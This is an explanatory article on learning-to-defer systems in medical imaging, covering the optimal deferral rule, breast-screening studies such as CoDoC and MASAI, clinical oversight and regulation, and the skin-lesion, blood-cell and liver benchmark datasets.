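# Deferral to dermatologists and radiologists in medical imaging AI: skin-lesion, liver and blood-cell tasks

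## What does it mean for an image classifier to defer to a clinician?

A medical image classifier is a program that assigns a diagnosis from a fixed list to an image, such as a close-up photograph of a mole. Ordinary classifiers return a diagnosis for every image, even when they are likely to be wrong. A system that defers can instead hand the image to a clinician, whose decision then stands. Learning to defer, or L2D, means training a system both to classify and to decide when to hand over, using information about how well the human performs. Researchers have tried this on several kinds of image, including photographs of skin lesions, microscope images of blood cells and CT scans of the liver.

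Given a photograph of a skin lesion, a system can either name a diagnosis or pass the photograph to a dermatologist. The diagnosis could be melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer), an ordinary mole, or a benign keratosis (a harmless growth). The classifier gives each diagnosis a probability and picks the most probable one. The rejector determines whether that pick becomes the answer or the photograph goes to the expert. In this literature, "expert" means whoever receives the deferred cases, regardless of skill, and in many experiments the expert is a program that imitates a clinician. The deferral rate is the share of cases sent to the expert, so if 150 of 1,000 photographs are deferred, the rate is 15%.

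### What deferral is not

"AI that assists the doctor" can mean several arrangements, and they fail in different ways.

Under advice, the clinician sees the image together with the software's suggestion and decides every case. *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026), a paper on what a system should disclose to a human decision-maker, distinguishes this from L2D, in which the system allocates the decision itself to either the model or the human. An advisory system allocates only information. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, lists diagnostic assistance of this sort under the heading *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*. The distinction matters most for the images that a deferring system keeps. A clinician has a chance to catch an adviser's mistake, but nobody looks at a kept image, so if the classifier confidently calls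 a melanoma a mole, the error reaches the patient unchecked.

Other software sorts a queue by urgency. FDA (2020), a rule from the US regulator of medical devices, describes a product that notifies a designated list of clinicians when time-sensitive scans are ready for review. An entry in FDA's *Product Classification* covers similar software for prioritising scans with lesions. The clinician still reads the scans, and the software affects only when that happens. The regulator calls this sorting "triage", but Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use the word while motivating models that decide some cases alone.

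Abstention is the concept closest to deferral. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that decline to answer when they are likely to be wrong, and distinguishes two reasons for declining. In ambiguity rejection, the model cannot correctly relate the image to a label, perhaps because two diagnoses look alike in images of that kind. In novelty rejection, the image is too unlike anything in the training data, for example because a sensor broke. A human may then take the rejected case, but the decision to reject it does not depend on anything about that human. The same is true of uncertainty-based deferral, in which a system hands over a case whenever the classifier's own uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

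Deferring without considering the doctor's skill can do harm. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives an example from dermatology. Suppose a model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, and so defers every case that might be one. If the doctor is even worse at detecting it, deferring these cases lowers accuracy, and the model should answer despite its uncertainty. For illnesses that the doctor knows well, the model should instead defer more readily than its own uncertainty would suggest.

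### The optimal rule

To say when a handover is right, one has to count errors for the classifier and the expert together. Write x for the image, y for the true diagnosis, h(x) for the classifier's answer and m for the expert's. Let r(x) be 0 when the classifier answers and 1 when the system defers. Mozannar and Sontag define the 0-1 system loss as

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

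Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over images and over the expert's answers. For any image, at most one of the two terms can be nonzero, because the system uses either the classifier's answer or the expert's. The loss is therefore the share of all images that the system gets wrong, and one minus the loss is the system accuracy.

Since the loss is an average over images, one can minimise it one image at a time. If the system answers by itself with diagnosis k, the chance of an error is 1 − P(y = k | x), which is smallest for the most probable diagnosis. If it defers, the chance of an error is 1 − P(m = y | x). The best system takes whichever is smaller:

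defer when P(m = y | x) ≥ max over k of P(y = k | x)

The system defers to the expert when the probability that the expert is right is at least as high as the classifier's highest class probability. This version of the rule gives ties to the expert, though either choice would have the same expected accuracy. The error count is hard to minimise directly, so training uses a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss.

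### One lesion, worked through

Suppose the classifier gives the lesion a probability of 0.60 of being a mole, 0.30 of being a melanoma and 0.10 of being a benign keratosis. Suppose also that the dermatologist has correctly diagnosed 70% of moles, 80% of melanomas and 60% of benign keratoses, and that this lesion is typical of its kind.

| True diagnosis | Classifier's probability | Dermatologist's accuracy | Product |
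|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Mole | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Benign keratosis | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.72, which is the probability that the dermatologist is right about this image. The classifier's best answer, "mole", is right with probability 0.60, so the system defers. Over a hundred images like this one, it makes 28 errors on average, while the classifier alone would make 40.

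The calculation so far ignores the dermatologist's time. Mozannar and Sontag allow for a consultation cost on top of the expert's errors. If that cost is 0.15, meaning that a consultation is as bad as 0.15 of a misdiagnosis, the total for deferral is 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.43, against 0.40 for the automatic answer, so the classifier keeps the image. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) states the same rule as a difference, for chains of models where one model can pass a case to the next. A model should defer only if the gain in the probability of being right exceeds the consultation cost. Here the gain is 0.12, which is less than 0.15.

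This result is hard to defend clinically. To save a consultation, the system would send home a patient with a 30% chance of melanoma. The problem is the 0-1 loss, which treats a missed melanoma as no worse than mistaking a mole for a keratosis. If a missed melanoma instead counts as ten ordinary errors, the automatic answer "mole" has an expected loss of 0.30 × 10 for melanoma plus 0.10 for keratosis, or 3.1. The dermatologist misses a melanoma here with probability 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06, which contributes 0.6 to the expected loss of deferring. Mistakes on moles add 0.18, mistakes on keratoses 0.04 and the consultation 0.15, for a total of 0.97, so deferral is again the better choice.

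This last comparison assumes that the automatic answer remains "mole". If the system could choose whichever option had the lowest expected loss, it would answer "melanoma" without consulting the dermatologist. The expected loss of that answer is 0.70, the probability that the lesion is something else, compared with 0.97 for deferral. It is this low because a false alarm still counts as one ordinary error, although in practice it may mean a frightened patient and needless surgery. If a false melanoma alarm counts as two errors, the expected loss of an automatic "melanoma" rises to 1.40. Deferral then has the lowest expected loss, at most 1.19 even if every mistake the dermatologist makes on a harmless lesion is such an alarm. The same probabilities have now supported deferral, an automatic "mole" and an automatic "melanoma", depending only on how the errors are weighted, and training data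 cannot supply those weights.

The probabilities are also somewhat suspect, because the dermatologist reaches 0.72 when the best guess from the image is right only 60% of the time. If 0.60 is the true figure, nobody working from the photograph alone can beat it on images like this one. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the standard explanation, which is that the human has information the model lacks. A dermatologist might know the patient's history or be able to feel the lesion. If both see only the same photograph, the human's advantage means the classifier falls short of the best possible one. Real networks often do, so deferring can still improve accuracy, but a better network might remove the need for it.

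The rule also needs calibration, that is, agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, apply this to the expert's chance of being right. If the system puts that chance at 70%, the expert should be right in about 70 of 100 such cases. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* shows that the penalty for a wrong allocation is proportional to the difference between the two parties' error probabilities, so a poor estimate does little harm when those probabilities are nearly equal. Suppose the lesion's true probabilities were 0.80 for a mole, 0.15 for melanoma and 0.05 for keratosis. The classifier would be right with probability 0.80 if it predicted a mole, and the dermatologist with probability 0.71, so under the plain 0-1 loss each hundred handovers would add nine errors.

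The formula also assumes that the dermatologist's accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60% don't depend on which other cases are in the same batch. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) reports a user study in which imbalanced sets of deferred cases could reduce people's accuracy on the majority class. A rejector that defers mostly one kind of lesion may therefore change the dermatologist's accuracy, which the formula treats as fixed.

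### Where the rule comes from

The idea of a machine that may decline to answer is much older than medical deep learning. Chow (1957) treated automatic character recognition as a problem in statistical decision theory. He assigned a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, then looked for the system with the lowest risk. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

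In this tradition, a rejection carries a constant penalty c and an error carries a penalty of 1, so the machine should answer only when its confidence is at least 1 − c. If c is 0.15, the threshold is 0.85, and the lesion, at 0.60, goes to a human regardless of who that human is. L2D replaces the constant with the probability that the person receiving the case will misclassify that image. For the dermatologist above, that probability is 0.28, so the threshold drops to 0.72 if consulting the dermatologist adds no penalty. The threshold would be different for another lesion or another dermatologist.

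Madras and colleagues made this replacement and gave learning to defer its name. They also proved that the older approach is a special case, because the two training objectives coincide when the human's loss is the same on every example. This is true of a human who never errs or who is equally likely to err on every example, but few doctors fit either description. The experiments used three simulated decision-makers: one accurate because of extra information, one strongly biased, and one inconsistent across groups of people. Madras and colleagues used simulation because real decision data were hard to obtain, which is still the case.

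Their formulation covered two-way decisions. Mozannar and Sontag extended the problem to any number of classes and proved that the rule given above is optimal. They also introduced a surrogate loss whose ideal solution follows that rule. Training with it requires only recorded samples of the expert's answers. Papers from 2026 still derive their deferral rules from the same comparison.

### Accuracy at every deferral rate

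Under the optimal rule, the deferral rate is whatever share of images satisfies the inequality. But a clinic may have dermatologist time for only one image in ten, so researchers often report how a system performs across all deferral rates, as an accuracy-deferral curve.

Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, plot two accuracy curves against the fraction of images deferred. Their network gives each image a score for every diagnosis and another for deferral. An image's priority for deferral is its deferral score minus its highest diagnosis score. They sort the test images by priority, defer the top fraction d, and let the classifier answer the rest, repeating this for every d from 0 to 1. One curve shows system accuracy, the share of all images that the classifier and expert together get right, and the other shows deferred-case accuracy, the share of deferred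 images that the expert gets right.

In a hypothetical test set of 100 images, the classifier alone is right on 80 and the expert alone on 85.

| Deferral rate | Classifier right, of images kept | Expert right, of images deferred | System accuracy | Deferred-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 100 | none deferred | 0.80 | undefined |
| 0.25 | 69 of 75 | 20 of 25 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 48 of 50 | 42 of 50 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
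| 0.75 | 25 of 25 | 63 of 75 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 1 | none kept | 85 of 100 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

At the left end of the system curve, the classifier decides every case, and at the right end, the expert does. In between, the system is more accurate than either alone because the classifier first defers the images on which it does worst. It would have been right on only 11 of the first 25, while the expert is right on 20. System accuracy peaks at a deferral rate of one half, beyond which the classifier would do better than the expert on the additional images deferred. Accuracy on deferred cases does not show this peak and keeps rising slowly to the end, because it leaves out how the classifier would have done on the same images.

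To compress a curve into one number, Strong and colleagues take the area under it and divide by the width of the range of deferral rates:

AURSAC(a, b) = (1 / (b − a)) · ∫ SysAcc(d) dd, for d from a to b

AURSAC stands for the area under the rejection system accuracy curve, and AURDAC for the area under the rejection deferral accuracy curve. AURDAC has the same form as AURSAC but uses deferred-case accuracy instead of system accuracy. Because of the division, each is an average accuracy over the chosen range. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an AURSAC of about 0.87 over the full range and an AURDAC of about 0.84 from a rate of 0.25 upward.

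The range of deferral rates affects comparisons between systems. The same paper suggests 0 to 0.1 for a setting that can defer few cases and 0 to 0.5 for a more cautious setting with more clinicians available, but its main results use the full range from 0 to 1. An average over the full range includes performance at deferral rates that a particular clinic would never use.

Any such curve applies to one collection of images and one group of experts. Image shift is a difference in images, patients or diseases between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use, such as photographs from a new camera. Expert shift is a difference between the experts seen in training and those who receive cases in use. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) studies one form of expert shift, in which the expert's reliability changes over time while the relation between inputs and labels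 stays fixed. If a locum who is right on only half of each kind of lesion replaced the dermatologist in the worked example, the 0-1 rule would leave the lesion with the classifier, whose probability of being right is 0.60 compared with the locum's 0.50, even though the photograph is the same.

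## Why do clinics leave some images to a clinician, and does it make care safer?

The usual case for deferral is that clinicians and classifiers make mistakes on different images, so each can catch some of the other's errors. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because screening programmes hold years of mammograms (X-rays of the breast) along with the radiologists' decisions and a record of which women turned out to have cancer. When researchers test systems on those records, a system that defers often does better than the classifier or the radiologist alone. A large randomised trial in Sweden has also had good results using software to set how much attention each mammogram gets. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram in that trial, so it can't show what happens when no radiologist looks at an image.

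These studies report sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom a reader or system flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom a reader or system clears. Screening programmes track the two separately because cancer is rare. If 6 women in 1,000 have it, a system that clears everyone is right 99.4% of the time but finds no cancers.

### How CoDoC learns when to defer

In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) describe a system they built called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). Google funded the work and employed most of the team. CoDoC is a rejector added to an existing classifier, and it works from the classifier's score for each image rather than the image itself. Mozannar and Sontag's method trains the classifier and the rejector together, which a hospital usually can't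 do because it buys the classifier as a finished product that it isn't allowed to alter. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the score, the clinician's decision, and the true result from a biopsy or laboratory test.

The classifier flags an image when its score z reaches a threshold θ. To train the rejector, one sorts the past cases into four groups, according to whether the patient had the disease and whether the clinician flagged it, and estimates how the scores in each group are spread. This allows a comparison of clinician and classifier at any score. Which of them does better depends on how much a clinic values sensitivity relative to specificity. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the weight on sensitivity. Let f₁(z) and f₀(z) be the densities of score z among patients with and without the disease. Let c₁(z) be the share of diseased patients at that score whom the clinician flags, and c₀(z)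 the share of healthy patients at that score whom the clinician clears. The advantage of deferring is then

A(z) = (1 − λ) · f₀(z) · c₀(z) − λ · f₁(z) · (1 − c₁(z)), if z ≥ θ

A(z) = λ · f₁(z) · c₁(z) − (1 − λ) · f₀(z) · (1 − c₀(z)), if z < θ

and CoDoC defers wherever A(z) is positive. Above the threshold the classifier would flag everyone, so a clinician can help only by clearing healthy patients and do harm only by clearing sick ones. Below it, the classifier would clear everyone, and the gains and losses swap places.

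Suppose, hypothetically, that a band of scores just above the threshold contains 2% of all cancers and 3% of all healthy women. If the clinician would flag 80% of those cancers and clear 90% of those healthy women, deferring lowers sensitivity by 0.4 percentage points (0.02 × 0.20) and raises specificity by 2.7 points (0.03 × 0.90). CoDoC therefore defers if sensitivity and specificity have equal weight. If a band of very high scores contains 30% of all cancers and 0.1% of all healthy women, deferring to the same clinician would lower sensitivity by 6 points and raise specificity by 0.09 points, so CoDoC leaves those images to the classifier.

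In practice, the past cases may include very few cancers. Many different score ranges then fit those cases equally well, and some of them will do badly on new patients. Dvijotham and colleagues smooth the estimated distributions, which leaves a single best set of ranges, and use a separate batch of cases to choose the amount of smoothing. With or without smoothing, CoDoC uses only the score, so it treats two mammograms with the same score alike, even if one shows the sort of cancer that radiologists find easily.

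### What CoDoC achieved

The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram. The second can see the first's opinion, and a third may arbitrate. Dvijotham and colleagues therefore had two human benchmarks from the records, the first reader's opinion alone and the final decision of the whole process.

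| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Classifier alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |

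All the sensitivities look low, partly because a cancer that came to light three years after the mammogram still counted as missed.

With double reading as the expert and CoDoC set for specificity, the system found about as many cancers as double reading did and raised fewer false alarms. Radiologists' readings fell by about two thirds, from 2.1 to 0.7 per woman. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives, but the drop calculated from their specificities is about a fifth, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. Recalls, where a woman comes back for more tests, fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. If detection stayed the same, the system avoided seven of roughly 38 false alarms per 1,000 women, which also fits the smaller figure.

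Their claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading, while using 15% of one reader's workload, holds up less well. At that setting, specificity is 96.5%, slightly better than double reading, but sensitivity is 64.4% against 67.6%, which means about 13 fewer of the 414 cancers were found. The statistical tests used a non-inferiority margin of five percentage points, so a system could count as "no worse" even with somewhat lower sensitivity. Whether the saved time justifies missing 13 more cancers is a clinical question, and I doubt many screening programmes would call the result superior.

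The gains also appeared with other readers and other software. In the English data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every individual reader, including those whose decisions were not used to train it. At a New York hospital, with a different manufacturer's classifier and only 26 cancers to tune on, it raised specificity from the radiologists' 84.5% to 90.9% at the same sensitivity and cut the reading by about half. That test set contained more cancer than ordinary screening does, so its recall rates would not apply in a normal clinic.

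The tuberculosis results were more mixed. The task was to decide from a chest X-ray who should have a genetic sputum test called Xpert. Dvijotham and colleagues used records of 23,954 people who came to three screening centres in Dhaka between 2014 and 2016, with readings by three radiologists and five commercial classifiers. For three of the classifiers, CoDoC raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points without a significant loss of sensitivity, but it required one radiologist reading for every three or four patients. CoDoC did not improve results for the other two classifiers.

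Dvijotham and colleagues checked whether a better rejector could have improved results for those two classifiers. They let CoDoC use up to ten separate score ranges and trained it on the test answers. This is not a fair evaluation, but it gives an upper limit on what any rule based on the score could achieve. That limit was barely above the performance of the classifiers alone. The two classifiers were better than the radiologists, and their scores did not help identify the cases where a radiologist would have done better.

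All of this evidence comes from replaying past records, and Google DeepMind (2023) calls the medical settings "hypothetical". The radiologists made their decisions while reading an ordinary stream of mammograms, whereas deferral would send them an unusual mix.

### Referring only the uncertain mammograms

A simpler method gives similar results when there is plenty of data. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, put two thresholds on a classifier's score. The system labels a mammogram normal if its score is below the lower threshold and suspicious if it is above the upper one. A radiologist reads the rest without seeing the classifier's output. This is uncertainty-based deferral, but the radiologists' skill does affect the choice of thresholds, which Leibig and colleagues made by checking how well the classifier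 and radiologists did together on earlier cases.

The classifier was developed on data from six German screening sites and tested at two others, on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms. Alone, it had lower sensitivity than the average radiologist (84.6% against 87.2%) and lower specificity (91.3% against 93.4%). When it handled only the mammograms it could classify with high confidence and left the rest to radiologists, sensitivity was 89.8% and specificity 94.3%, both higher than either achieved alone. The system correctly cleared 63% of mammograms without a radiologist. This is good evidence that the classifier and radiologists make different mistakes, so a classifier that is less accurate than radiologists overall can still be worth using on the mammograms where its confidence is high.

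However, the study can't measure how many cancers such a system would miss. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so any that both radiologists missed were not counted. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept all of the classifier's confident answers, although they could overrule them in the proposed product. Vara, which develops the software, funded the study and employed four of its six authors.

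Later figures from routine practice are encouraging. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* cites PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women. Radiologists detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recall rates were about the same. The study did not randomly assign women to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### The randomised trial

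The Swedish trial, MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), did use random assignment. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, about nine in ten of them all, and two radiologists read those with a score of 10. The radiologists saw the score and, for scores of 8 and above, marks on suspicious areas. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

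The software in MASAI determined how many radiologists read each mammogram and provided information to help them read it, but it never decided a case. In a deferral system, no radiologist would have read the low-scoring mammograms.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, reported the final results in January 2026, covering more than 105,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds after a clear result. A screening method that misses more cancers should have a higher rate. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

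Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not more than 20% worse, and it did, but it did not show that interval cancers fell.

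The reduction in workload is much clearer. In the interim analysis of about 80,000 women, Lång and colleagues counted 44% fewer readings with AI than without (46,345 versus 83,231) and more detected cancers (244 versus 203).

Clearing every mammogram that scores 9 or less without a radiologist would be a mistake, because some cancers score below 10. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The other 10% to 13% scored in the range that one radiologist read in MASAI. If the same share applied to the 244 cancers in MASAI's AI group, about 24 to 32 would have depended on that radiologist. A real deferral system could use a much lower cut-off and miss fewer cancers, but MASAI didn't test one.

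Pooling the studies does not settle the question either. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, groups Leibig-style referral with MASAI-style routing and finds the same cancer detection as standard reading, with 11% fewer recalls. But the thresholds in each study were chosen to preserve the programme's usual sensitivity, so equal detection is partly a result of the design.

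### A missed cancer costs more than a needless referral

As in the earlier skin-lesion example, counting a missed cancer as worse than other errors can favour deferring more often. In Leibig and colleagues' external data, one pair of thresholds cleared 73.8% of mammograms, with a sensitivity of 86.8% and a specificity of 95.9%. A more cautious pair cleared 44.5%, which raised sensitivity to 93.3% but lowered specificity to 91.0%.

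Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have a cancer that screening can find. The cautious setting would find about four more of those cancers and send about 490 more healthy women's mammograms to a panel of radiologists for discussion. That is roughly 125 extra false alarms per extra cancer found, before the panel rules any out.

The objection is that false alarms can do harm, and so can detecting some of the extra cancers. In MASAI's interim analysis, 60 of the cancers in the AI group were in situ, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the control group. Some in situ cancers would never have harmed the woman. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' diagnoses, points out that none of the MASAI analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

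Skin cancer services route patients with the same asymmetry. DERM, a classifier from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses photographs of lesions from people whom a GP has referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. Where the NHS uses it autonomously, DERM may discharge patients whose lesions it classifies as benign, while those with lesions it classifies as suspicious go to a dermatologist. A dermatologist therefore sees any lesion that DERM classifies as melanoma, however confident the classification is. In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS in England on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM for use while services collect more evidence.

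### Some diseases are not on the classifier's list

A clinician can notice a disease that is missing from the classifier's fixed list. Dvijotham and colleagues acknowledge that, in the tuberculosis data, a radiologist might see other diseases on the chest X-ray that the software does not report. Scoring only for tuberculosis gives the radiologist no credit for finding them. This happened in the MASAI trial, where radiologists recalled some women because of enlarged lymph nodes and the diagnosis was lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system. Lång and colleagues left these women out of the analysis because the trial was about breast cancer.

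Deferral protects patients with diseases unfamiliar to the classifier only if their images reach the clinician. The classifier may confidently misclassify such a disease, and a rejector that relies on the classifier's score will then not send the case to the clinician.

In blood microscopy, an automated analyser photographs the white cells on a smear and sorts them by type, and a trained reader then checks the groups and moves any misplaced cells. This check matters because the rare cells are often the important ones. If 2 cells in a count of 100 are blasts, the immature cells that can indicate leukaemia, and the analyser labels both as lymphocytes, an abnormal result looks normal even though 98% of the cells are sorted correctly. This arrangement is advice rather than deferral, and it takes more of the reader's time because the reader checks all the cells, not just those the analyser refers.

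### The clinician knows more than the image shows

A woman may come to screening with a lump that does not show up on her mammogram. The Swedish programme recalls women who report such symptoms if the mammogram cannot safely be called normal, and MASAI kept that practice.

This is a good reason to involve a clinician but a weaker reason for deferral, because the rejector usually has only the image. If a patient has a lump but her mammogram looks normal, the system may clear the image, and nobody asks about the lump. A deferral system would need a separate rule that sends patients with symptoms to a clinician whatever the score. The advantage also disappears if the clinician receives only the image, as can happen when a dermatologist assesses lesions remotely.

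In ultrasound screening for liver cancer, which results a radiologist should check depends on which error the clinic most wants to avoid. Checking scans in which the software finds no lesion protects against missed tumours, and checking lesions it classifies as cancer reduces false alarms. Neither check makes up for a poor scan, because the person holding the probe chooses where to look and which frames to save. A tumour in a part of the liver that nobody scanned won't appear in those frames.

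### Someone has to answer for the decision

When a patient is harmed, someone has to be able to explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Sánchez cites an opinion article from September 2026 which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part. Sánchez also writes that a clinician may be liable both for following a wrong recommendation and for rejecting a right one.

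Making a clinician responsible for a decision doesn't make the decision safer, however. When the system decides on an image itself, no clinician has made a judgement, so responsibility has to lie with whoever built the system, bought it or set its thresholds. Individual clinicians are also badly placed to notice when a system fails in general, because they see its results one patient at a time. Sánchez describes software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers did, they found that it missed two thirds of cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false.

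Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Medical devices that use AI count as high-risk if they need an independent safety assessment. The Act requires oversight of the system as a whole and doesn't require a clinician to look at every image, so a deferral system could comply. These duties will not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them.

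Device regulators already set a more specific limit through a device's intended use. The manufacturer states which patients and images the device is for, who may use it, and whether it advises or decides, and the regulator assesses it on those terms. US regulations, for instance, describe automated devices for blood smears as locating the cells so that an operator can identify and classify them. Evidence that software works as an adviser does not show that it can safely clear patients alone. A hospital that added a rejector to an approved advisory classifier would be changing its intended use, even if the classifier's code stayed the same.

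Regulators can accept autonomous decisions when the task is narrow enough. Sánchez reports a trial of software that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its answers. Among 900 people, the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

### When the human check goes wrong

Clinicians can rely on software too much. In one experiment that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong on 12 of the 40 test cases, far more often than real products are, so the size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to practice. In a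 smaller study, ten NHS readers looked at a set of cancers that the software had failed to mark. They found 71% of them without the software and 39% with it.

These experiments studied the effect of advice. Deferral avoids part of the problem if the clinician never sees the classifier's answer, which is why Leibig and colleagues hid it. The clinician still learns from the referral that the system did not decide the case alone, and may become more suspicious or hesitant as a result.

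Deferral may also weaken clinicians' skills over time. Sánchez describes a Polish study of colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a camera, at four centres that had started using AI routinely. Before AI was introduced, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so a change in the patients could explain some of the drop. Radiologists might lose skill in a similar way if deferral means they stop seeing ordinary cases, but the Polish study is only indirect evidence for that.

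Deferral can also add delay. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that screening programmes are short of radiologists, and a deferred image has to wait for one. In breast screening the wait may still be shorter than before, because the system takes most of the normal images out of the queue. But if a tuberculosis clinic that had been acting on software alone adopted CoDoC, about a third or a quarter of its patients would need a radiologist's opinion before anyone decided on a sputum test. If the radiologist is elsewhere, some of those patients may have to come back another day.

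Sometimes a human check adds very little. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in ScreenTrustCAD, where AI and radiologists read the same mammograms, AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). One of the tuberculosis classifiers that CoDoC could not improve had a sensitivity of 92.8% and a specificity of 69.1%, while the radiologists had 89.4% and 62.4%. Sending more of its cases to those radiologists at random would have produced more missed infections and more needless tests. A clinic can find out beforehand whether a human check would add little by running the upper-limit check on its own records, if it has kept the scores, the clinicians' decisions and the true results.

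## What do the skin, blood-cell and liver image sets contain?

The mammography studies could use radiologists' recorded decisions. Much of the research on learning to defer relies on public image sets that contain only images and their correct answers. Strong and colleagues, for example, test their system on HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion photographs, on blood-cell images from a hospital in Barcelona, and on CT images they call "Liver Tumours".

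HAM10000 presents a real diagnostic problem, though two thirds of its images show ordinary moles and many lesions appear in more than one image. The blood-cell images are tidier than a real smear, and an ordinary network classifies nearly all of them correctly. The eleven classes in the liver task appear to be organs, so the task almost certainly does not involve diagnosing tumours.

### The skin lesions in HAM10000

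HAM10000, short for "Human Against Machine with 10000 training images", contains 10,015 images of skin lesions. Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, describe assembling the set from 20 years of images from the dermatology department of the Medical University of Vienna and Rosendahl's skin cancer practice in Queensland, Australia. Doctors took the photographs through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that shows more of a lesion than the naked eye can see.

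| Diagnosis | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mole | 6,705 | 66.9% |
| Melanoma | 1,113 | 11.1% |
| Benign keratosis | 1,099 | 11.0% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 514 | 5.1% |
| Actinic keratosis or Bowen's disease | 327 | 3.3% |
| Vascular lesion | 142 | 1.4% |
| Dermatofibroma | 115 | 1.1% |

Basal cell carcinoma is a common cancer that rarely spreads but destroys the tissue around it. Actinic keratosis and Bowen's disease can become invasive cancer. Dermatofibromas and most vascular lesions are harmless.

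Some of these classes cover more than one disease. "Benign keratosis" includes three kinds of growth that may look different through a dermatoscope. One of them, the lichen-planus-like keratosis, can resemble melanoma so closely that doctors often remove it to check.

The two sites also see different patients. The Vienna site is a referral centre for people at high risk of melanoma, many of whom have a large number of moles. The Queensland practice offers primary care in an area where skin cancer is common, and its patients typically have severe sun damage, which is often visible in the skin around the lesion.

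Tschandl and colleagues removed blurred photographs, lesions on the eye, under the nails or on mucous membranes, and lesions without any pigment. They also removed cases in which the pathologist was unsure, such as one reported as "favor nevus but cannot rule out evolving melanoma in situ" ("nevus" means mole). These exclusions make sense for a benchmark, which needs one right answer per image, but they remove many of the cases for which a clinic would most want a second opinion. HAM10000 therefore contains no melanomas without pigment, such as those in Madras and colleagues' example.

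### Where the diagnoses come from

For 53.3% of the images, a pathologist examined tissue from the lesion under a microscope. Tschandl and colleagues accepted three other kinds of evidence for the rest. The data file published with the images gives the method used for each image.

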